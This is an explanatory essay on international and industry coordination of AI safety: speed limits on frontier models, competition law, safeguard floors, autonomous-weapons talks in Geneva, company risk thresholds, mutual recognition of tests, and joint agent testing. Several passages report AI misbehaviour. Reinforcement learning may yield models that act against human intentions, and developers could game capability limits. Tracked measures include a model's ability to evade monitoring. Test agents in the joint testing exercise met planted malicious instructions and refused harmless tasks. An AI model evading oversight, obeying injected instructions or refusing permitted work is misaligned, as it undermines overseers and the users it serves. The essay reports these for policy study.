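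Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems or behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher.

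The measure is also easy to game, because a developer can stay within the limit by making its model look worse at predicting text. Kaplan argues that changes to training that take almost no extra resources could raise the loss without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could still write excellent software. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, could be hard to distinguish from ordinary research.

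Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

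Larsen and colleagues worry that if researchers keep improving their methods while a limit holds, a company that later breaks it could use those unused discoveries to catch up very quickly, and so could a rival that steals them. Whoever abandoned the limit first would then benefit from it most. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time. They would prefer that it also restrict building up unused methods.

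Kaplan suggests tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures makes the limits harder to evade, since a trick that raises the loss would not hide a high capability score, but it also gives companies more to disagree about. If one measure is above its limit and three are below, the companies need a rule for combining them, just as allies need one for combining their ceilings.

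### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement of this kind could break competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among the leading AI companies not to build better products would be open to legal challenge. Good intentions are a limited defence. In 1978, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the US Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

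European regulators have also punished an agreement to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier than they might have been, while a limit on AI is meant to make products safer. Regulators may consider this difference, but AI developers could not be sure in advance that they would.

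Conditional commitments carry less legal risk when each company decides independently. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as one in which laboratories individually adopt common limits. But "we will if you do" closely resembles an offer, and if rivals respond to it, a court might infer an agreement. Sharing test results or warnings about security flaws is safer because it doesn't restrict what any company sells.

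Competition law also protects against the risk that companies will favour limits that suit them. A fixed cap on capability lets weaker competitors catch up with the leader, while a limit on the speed of progress preserves the leader's advantage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

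Governments can remove much of the legal risk. Amodei says some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government must supervise these agreements, which answers part of Karpf's objection.

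Legislation would go further, since companies would not have to rely on their competitors' promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for such a law. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A national law would not bind developers abroad, so Amodei's original plan also calls for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance.

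## Minimum floors

A law of the kind Amodei proposes can set a floor for safeguards and leave stricter developers alone, without requiring every developer to work in the same way. Partners can also write a floor into a treaty, a contract or a voluntary declaration. Because a floor for safeguards limits how much autonomy AI systems can have, it can keep the most permissive partner from setting the standard, as long as it binds that partner.

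### What a floor needs

Suppose the harbour partners agree that an officer must always be able to veto the disabling of a drone. A has to move from level 3 to level 2, B changes nothing, and C can keep its rule that a human approves every time. Under full harmonisation, all three would have the same rule, so if they chose the veto, C would have to drop its approval requirement. A shared principle like NATO's requires much less, since A and C can both say that they already comply.

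An effective floor needs a minimum level, a common way to measure it, an inspector and a penalty for falling short. The harbour partners might require that the officer have at least ten seconds to veto, measured in the system's log from when the alert reaches the officer's screen. An inspector from another partner would read the logs, and a partner that broke the rule twice would lose C's radar data. Without the agreed measure, A could start counting when the radar first detects the drone and report ten seconds, even if the officer had only four. A would also have little reason to slow down without the inspector or the penalty.

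### Two more years of talks in Geneva

If every partner has a veto, the floor can't be higher than the least willing partner accepts. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, decide by consensus, so each has a veto. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade before their review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

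Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The chair of the responsible committee proposed a slower schedule ending in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. The count includes states that were only open to negotiating, but other reports also describe a clear majority.

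The text grew weaker over the week. The table is based on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a detailed account in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome.

| Time | What the parties would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument" |
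| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A group of government experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The parties will then decide by consensus again, so any of them can still block a binding text.

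Reports agree that Russia obstructed the conference but differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold's headline names both countries, but the article attributes the last deletions to Russia, which reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers such as the European Union. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and that the United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines. Advocacy groups placed the blame "largely" on Russia, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A Swiss report excerpted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal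 consensus*, singles out the United States among the opponents.

Russia's veto probably decided the final wording, though the United States seems to have wanted a similarly weak result and to have helped bring it about. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries had already removed safeguards from an earlier draft in September. None of the accounts shows whether the United States would have blocked a mandate by itself, and it didn't need to, since one veto is enough. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, and France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. If Russia changed its mind, several other countries might still object.

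The states that wanted rules were more afraid of failure. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States have done that before, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate treaties after talks under this convention disappointed them. Those treaties are much stricter than anything the convention could have produced, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

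### Voluntary declarations

A non-binding declaration does not need consensus, because unwilling states can decline to sign. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls on states to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states began endorsing in November 2023 omits this.

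The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM.

| Text | Support | Major powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states | Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Almost 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states | China, Russia |
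| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 governments present | China, Russia, United States |

Making texts voluntary hasn't been enough to get the strongest military powers to sign them. By 2026 even the United States, which had led the voluntary approach, declined to sign. These texts also lack most of what a floor needs, because they ask for adequate testing or training without saying how much is adequate, and they provide no inspectors or penalties. Still, a government can cite them when an ally that signed refuses to explain how it tested a shared system.

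### Keeping everyone or going further without some

Partners that can't agree on a high floor must choose between a low one that everybody accepts and a higher one that some refuse. Suppose five partners rate their safeguards from 0 to 4 and currently practise levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. The highest floors they would accept are 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4, respectively. A partner that rejects a floor keeps its current level.

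| Floor | Partners that accept | Resulting levels | Total | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 11 | 0 |

Unanimity produces a floor of 1, which is min(1, 3, 3, 4, 4). It binds all five partners but raises only the first partner's safeguards, so the total rises by 1. A floor of 3 loses the first partner but raises the second partner's safeguards by two levels and the third's by one, so the total rises by 3.

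The floor of 3 is better if harms add up. For example, if each extra level prevents one accident a year, the floor of 3 prevents three accidents a year and the floor of 1 prevents only one. The floor of 1 is better if the outcome depends on the weakest partner, as when any of the five could leak a model they share. It raises the lowest level from 0 to 1, while the floor of 3 leaves the first partner at 0 and wastes the others' extra effort.

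Autonomous weapons involve both kinds of harm. Each civilian killed by mistake adds to the total harm, so a treaty without Russia or the United States could still save lives in the operations of the states that joined. The spread of weapons to armed groups is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one careless exporter may be enough to supply them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even build.

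Partners may also be able to combine the two floors. If all five accept level 1 and the four willing partners also commit to level 3, the levels become 1, 3, 3, 3 and 4. This gives a total of 14 and a lowest level of 1, a better result than either floor alone. France's idea of a document with binding and non-binding parts could work similarly. But the second and third partners might accept only the lower floor once it exists, which would bring the total back to 11.

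All these figures depend on strict partners staying strict. If they relaxed to a floor of 1, the total would fall from 10 to 5, and the agreement would have made things worse. A low floor is therefore safest when partners have their own reasons to exceed it, such as national law.

### Comparing companies' thresholds

AI developers publish thresholds too, but these describe dangerous abilities that require stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, tries to turn the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common floors. Anterola and colleagues define harmonisation as a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, so a company could still be stricter. They compared versions of the companies' frameworks dated between April 2025 and April 2026.

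| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Biological weapons, lower tier | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats |
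| Automated AI research | Progress at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automation | Progress substantially faster than in the past | A new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, for several months |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns harm, while OpenAI's concerns what a model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. In April 2026, the lack of a common threshold led to different treatment of similar models. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5's cyber capability as "High" and introduced safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that would require precautions, though the company could still take them.

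#### A common unit for cyber risk

To compare thresholds about harm with thresholds about ability, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attacks a year, P is the probability that an attack succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. For attacks that take over a large company's network, the estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success, which comes to $100 billion a year without AI. It also assumes that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

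The estimated extra harm from ten types of attack totals $67.9 billion a year if the model is publicly available through an API, which lets customers use it from their own software. The estimate depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Release | Estimated extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
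| API for vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

These numbers illustrate the method and are not forecasts. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs for each type of attack so that the harm without AI would total $500 billion, an outside estimate that could plausibly range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They had no measurements of how well vetting keeps attackers out. Their firmest conclusion is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year, because this holds even at the low end of that range. The calculation could also understate the harm, because it counts only additional attacks. If existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, network takeovers alone would cause another $20 billion of harm.

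Under the proposed cyber floor, which doesn't depend on these dollar figures, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The test would fix the number of attempts and limit the model to 100 million tokens, because models succeed more often when they can process more text. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so a first success marked a real change. Two companies' models had passed that point by April, so Anterola and colleagues also propose higher thresholds for finding flaws in real software and for breaking into well-defended targets.

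The proposed rule that the lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero would not prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, as it is meant to. With the proposed type of interval, one success in ten already puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Requiring more than 1% would work better, since a model would then need two successes in ten.

Outside testers could run the simulated attack today. Checking whether a company keeps criminals away from its model is harder, because auditors would need access to its records on vetting, account theft and failed filters. Nobody can yet compel a company to provide all this for a common floor, so Anterola and colleagues call their cyber floor verifiable but not enforceable.

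#### Why biology has no floor yet

The three companies describe the lower tier of biological risk in similar terms, which should make a common floor easier to set. But Anterola and colleagues could not set one because no existing test measures the danger well enough.

The paper divides an attack into stages and multiplies their probabilities of success. If planning succeeds half the time and the practical work that follows succeeds 0.2% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 0.2%. Many tests measure knowledge that is useful for planning, and leading models already score near the maximum on some of them. The paper would therefore base a floor on how much a model helps with the practical stages, where evidence is scarce.

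Sophisticated biological attacks, unlike cyberattacks, almost never happen, so experts would have to estimate each stage's probability without a record to check against. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering a whole attack, but outsiders can't repeat them. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so these differences may be due to chance.

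#### A speed limit for automated AI research

Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead. A company would cross the floor if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

These numbers were chosen to reconcile Anthropic's threshold with OpenAI's. A year at twice the normal rate of progress produces 12 extra months of progress, and so do three months at five times the normal rate, because (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either.

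The paper applies the test to Mythos Preview, using an index that combines scores from several benchmarks. Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161, a gain of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, which is below the floor.

The floor would miss slower acceleration that lasts longer. Progress at three times the normal rate for a year would produce 24 extra months of progress, twice as much as either company's threshold implies, without reaching five times the trend. A limit on the total extra progress within any 12 months would catch this. Mythos Preview had already reached about 61% of that limit in 134 days.

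The proposed test also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so outside auditors might have to test models before release. Even so, this is the paper's most usable floor, since it relies mainly on public scores and dates. The companies' wording differs more here than for biology, which suggests a shared measure matters more than shared wording.

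### Floors in American state law

Developers also face legal floors in several American states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York also requires a framework but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

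A developer covered by all three laws has to meet the strictest version of each requirement. It must report to New York within 72 hours even though California allows 15 days, and it must pay for audits because Illinois requires them. The states didn't have to agree on this result because each law applies independently, whereas the parties in Geneva could adopt only what the least willing accepted. The state laws have this effect because they don't contradict each other and a large developer can't easily give up customers in three big states. Congress could still replace them with one weaker national rule.

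The state laws do more to make developers disclose their safeguards than to set a minimum level for them. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared floor. A developer can therefore be fined for falling short of ambitious promises, but not for making weak ones and keeping them. Illinois's audits add an independent check, but the same problem will remain if auditors compare a company's conduct only with its own promises.

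The penalties are also small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. These companies may worry more about bad publicity.

California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, that harm must come from a single incident, so the annual totals in the cyber estimates can't show whether a model crosses the legal threshold.

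### Exceptions for defence

Reluctant governments can accept a high floor more easily if it doesn't cover their armed forces. EU members regard national security as their own responsibility. The AI Act's exemption for military and national security systems let them adopt a detailed law without first agreeing on rules for weapons.

The exemption depends on how people use a system. If B sells its harbour software only to navies, the Act doesn't apply. If B also sells it to port police in the EU, the police version must meet the Act's requirements, even if both versions contain the same model. The police might have a legal right to documentation and oversight features that the navy could get only through its contract.

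The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, which the organisation's founding statute also excludes. Under the convention, governments can also exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Britain, the EU, Israel and the United States were among the first to sign.

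In Geneva, by contrast, the parties couldn't exempt defence because weapons were the whole subject, so they weakened the text instead. An exemption avoids weakening the requirements for everything still covered, but it means that neither European text sets a minimum for the harbour system's use of force. That minimum has to come from the law of war, each partner's national rules, and whatever A, B and C write into their own agreement.

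## Mutual recognition of rules, tests and certificates

Partners that agree on a floor still have to decide who checks that a system meets it. If A, B and C each test the harbour software, the supplier must pass three sets of tests and may have to repeat them after every update. Under mutual recognition, each partner accepts what the others have approved under their own rules. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier, 2011) describes the same arrangement between financial regulators, who treat each other's regulation or supervision as an adequate substitute for their own.

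### What a partner can accept

Some forms of recognition require much more trust than others. For example, if A's laboratory has tested the harbour software, C has to decide how much of that work to accept.

| What C accepts | Whose rules apply | What A's laboratory does | What C still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's rules | A's | Tests and certifies the software | Whether A's rules are good enough overall |
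| A's test results | C's | Tests the software | Whether the results satisfy C's rules |
| A's testing bodies | C's | Tests and certifies the software | Which laboratories are competent |

If C accepts A's rules, software that A approved for level 3 may operate in C's harbour with nobody watching. If C accepts only A's test results, A's laboratory might report that the software mistakes 3% of fishing boats for military vessels, and C decides whether that is too many. If C accepts A's testing bodies, the laboratory checks that the software always waits for human approval, as C's rules require, and C honours the certificate.

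Accepting only the testing bodies seems the safest choice for C, which keeps all its rules. However, *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) explains that this saves less work than one might expect, because laboratories have to learn every partner's rules and suppliers may still have to make a separate version for each market. In 2004 the European Commission reviewed its own agreements of this kind and concluded that they had proved unattainable without common or equivalent standards.

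Partners can accept each other's test results more easily if they report them in the same way. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable label to accompany an AI system and report its bias, energy use and data sources. Each jurisdiction would keep its own thresholds. The harbour partners would need different measurements, such as the number of seconds available for an officer to use a veto.

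### The Cassis de Dijon judgment

German law once required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol. Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, contains 15% to 20%, so an importer could not sell it in Germany. In *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that Germany had to admit drinks lawfully made and sold in another member state, which meant accepting France's rule as good enough.

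The court still let a country enforce its own rule where this was necessary for tax supervision, public health, fair trading or consumer protection. Germany argued that weak drinks make people tolerate alcohol more easily. The judges replied that German shops already sold many weak drinks and that people often dilute strong ones. Germany also argued that producers of weaker drinks had an unfair advantage, because alcohol, which was heavily taxed, was the most expensive ingredient. The judges thought a label showing the strength would solve that.

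Germany also warned that the most permissive country would end up setting everyone's standard. If France's limit applied to imports, Germany would have to extend it to its own producers, and any country could lower the limit for the whole Community without consulting the others. The court found that the minimum alcohol content served no purpose important enough to override free trade, but it did not show that Germany's warning couldn't come true.

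The judgment is therefore a weak precedent for making C accept A's autonomy rules, since safety is a much better reason to refuse than a liqueur's alcohol content. Labels are also less useful here, because the crew of a fishing boat can't choose which weapons guard the harbour in the way that a shopper can read a label and buy something else.

The EU later built a broader system, in which an approved body in any member state can certify many products for the whole market. The products must meet common European requirements, each country supervises its own certifiers, and the European Commission and the court can enforce the arrangement. Military allies rarely have a common enforcer.

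### Why recognition needs continuing oversight

Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe mutual recognition that works in practice as "managed". Partners decide how similar their rules must be beforehand, how automatic acceptance is, which activities it covers, and what happens if something goes wrong. They can be lenient on one of these and strict on another. C might accept A's software immediately for tracking cargo ships, with A's logs open to inspection, and consider accepting it for drone defence after a year of good results.

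Continuing oversight matters because rules, budgets and staff keep changing after the partners reach an agreement. Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish trust between individual officials from confidence in an institution, which grows through monitoring and regular exchange. An agreement that depends on personal trust between two officials may not last after they retire.

The United States and the EU had trouble carrying out their 1997 mutual recognition agreement, which covered six sectors, including medical devices, medicines and telecommunications equipment. American trade officials pushed for it, but the regulators who would have to rely on European certificates were less willing. The Food and Drug Administration and the workplace safety agency OSHA obstructed the agreement where they thought it might compromise their work. Telecommunications went better, partly because the industry wanted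 the agreement and the US regulator began letting private laboratories certify equipment. Defence ministers could face the same resistance if they sign a recognition agreement that their own weapons-safety officials distrust.

A partner may also be willing to enforce a standard but lack the means. The EU has paid for refrigerators and advice so that African exporters could meet its rules on fish. For AI, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) suggests that the British and American AI institutes share their evaluation standards and testing software with other countries' institutes.

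If oversight fails, a partner can stop recognising the other's approvals. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this the "nuclear option" and note that it may be hard to use once a technology has spread. They doubt that Britain could in practice stop its citizens from watching foreign satellite television. C would have a similar problem if its harbour depended on software that A had certified, because suspending the certificate would switch off part of C's defence. C would need a replacement, or a way to run the same software at a lower level of autonomy.

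### Choosing the laxest authority

Suppose three authorities test AI systems and pass unsafe ones 2%, 5% and 20% of the time. If every partner accepts a certificate from any of them, a developer that suspects its system is unsafe will apply to the third. Thurnherr worries that developers might relocate to countries with the weakest safety standards, but under mutual recognition they could benefit from those standards without moving.

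A developer whose system is rejected can also try another authority. If the authorities' errors are independent, all three reject an unsafe system 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 74.5% of the time, so a developer that tries each in turn gets it approved 25.5% of the time. If the two stricter authorities miss only faults that the third also misses, the approval rate stays at 20%.

| Arrangement | Chance that an unsafe system gets in |
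|---|---|
| All three authorities must approve it | 0.02% |
| The developer chooses one authority | 20% |
| The developer tries each in turn | 25.5% |
| The developer tries each in turn, but a floor cuts the third authority's error rate to 5% | 11.6% |
| The same floor applies and the developer gets one attempt | 5% |

The simplest remedy is a shared minimum standard for both the rules and the quality of testing. In the example, raising the third authority to the second one's standard cuts the developer's chance of success by more than half.

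Authorities can also require developers to disclose failed applications, and can refuse to retest a system until the developer has fixed the fault. Since authorities sometimes reject safe systems by mistake, developers would need a right of appeal. Companies may resist disclosing their failed applications. Thurnherr would not share pre-release test results across the whole international network, because leaks could help rivals and make companies less cooperative. A register that recorded only the system, the date and the failed requirement would reveal less.

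In a peer audit, partners retest some of the systems that the others have approved. If an authority has approved 50 systems, 5 of them unsafe, a random sample of 10 has a 69% chance of including at least one unsafe system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stronger version, in which an international agency would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced AI. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

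An audit has consequences because partners have the right to suspend recognition. If the other partners stop accepting the third authority's certificates, developers seeking access to those partners' markets have no reason to apply there. The threat of suspension works only if the partners can manage without the systems already certified, which is why aviation is a useful test.

### The 737 MAX

Approving an airliner would cost much more if every country repeated all the tests. The United States and the EU divide the work under an agreement in force since 2011. The authority where the manufacturer is based leads the certification. The other validates the result and can concentrate on new or unusual features, or on differences between the two sets of rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety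 Agency (EASA) then validated it.

The aircraft had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. False sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

MCAS was nominally a level 2 system, because pilots could counteract it and switch it off. But Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, so the crew on the first flight could override the system but had never heard of it. An authority that accepts a certificate for a supervised system also needs to know what the supervisors have learned about it.

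The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, so EASA's acceptance depended partly on Boeing's examination of its own product. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know this. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

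A separate European test might also have missed the fault if Boeing had given EASA the same incomplete documents. The two authorities' errors would not have been independent. An audit adds more protection if the auditors fly the aircraft or run the software themselves.

Recognition also affected what happened between the crashes. After the first one, the FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A recognition agreement should require authorities to share such estimates with their partners, who could then decide whether to wait for a correction.

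EASA suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights two days after the aircraft's second crash, and the FAA followed a day later. EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself. It reviewed the flight controls more broadly than the changes to MCAS required, examined how crews would cope with failures, and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft. It let the aircraft return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did, with some conditions of its own. For example, it temporarily banned certain precision approaches and let crews silence a false stall warning that might distract them.

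Until the crashes, the most permissive authority had in effect set the standard, because Europe had largely accepted its judgment. The right to suspend then let Europe decide for itself, but EASA used that right only after two accidents, and it could do so because airlines had other aircraft to fly.

### Recognition in AI law

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows the EU to authorise testing bodies in non-EU countries with which it has concluded an agreement. These bodies must meet the same requirements as European ones, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. They would apply the Act's rules, not their own country's. For example, the Act generally requires systems that identify people remotely by their faces to be designed so that nobody acts on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. A Japanese laboratory authorised under Article 39 would have to check for this safeguard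 even if Japanese law did not require it.

The EU does not appear to have made an agreement under Article 39 yet. Its recognition agreements with countries such as Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States predate the Act. A new agreement would affect a limited range of systems, because companies can assess most of the Act's listed high-risk uses themselves. Outside testers matter mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need independent approval.

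The Act makes it harder for companies to shop around among testing bodies. A company must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and the bodies must tell each other which certificates they refuse or withdraw. An agreement under Article 39 should extend that exchange to foreign laboratories, since a developer rejected in Europe could otherwise apply to a laboratory abroad that doesn't know about the rejection.

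Some American states let companies meet a state requirement by complying with another law. California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers can then choose to follow that rule instead. A developer that chooses the federal rule and breaks it also violates California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the rule no longer meets that standard. This recognition is one-sided and covers only incident reports, so California doesn't have to accept a federal judgment that a model is safe. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, similarly let companies reuse an impact assessment written for another law if the two assessments were reasonably similar in scope and effect.

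### The institutes' joint tests

Before governments can accept each other's test results, they need to know whether their testers would reach the same result. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models, and government institutes have run joint tests. The institutes' network, founded in 2024, has ten members, including the United States and the EU, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

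*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes a first trial on one model, led by American, British and Singaporean institutes. A second test, in February 2025, examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, concerned AI agents and is the most relevant to autonomy. Nine members of the network took part, but the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the methods and results.

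#### Fraud and leaked information

One part of the test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks asked for something harmful, which the agent should refuse. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction, which it should ignore. A third group was vague or had a hidden risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Here the agent could ask for clarification or leave out the password.

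The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The best pass rates in the previous test, which used conversations and different models and tasks, had reached about 99%. These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it couldn't operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Partners would need separate figures depending on whether they worried about overcautious or dangerous systems.

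In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, people and two other models graded the agents' work. The models' grades differed from the human grades in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were more lenient in most languages. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders failed these agents for starting, while some grading models passed them because they had not finished. Partners that use different graders could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same test record.

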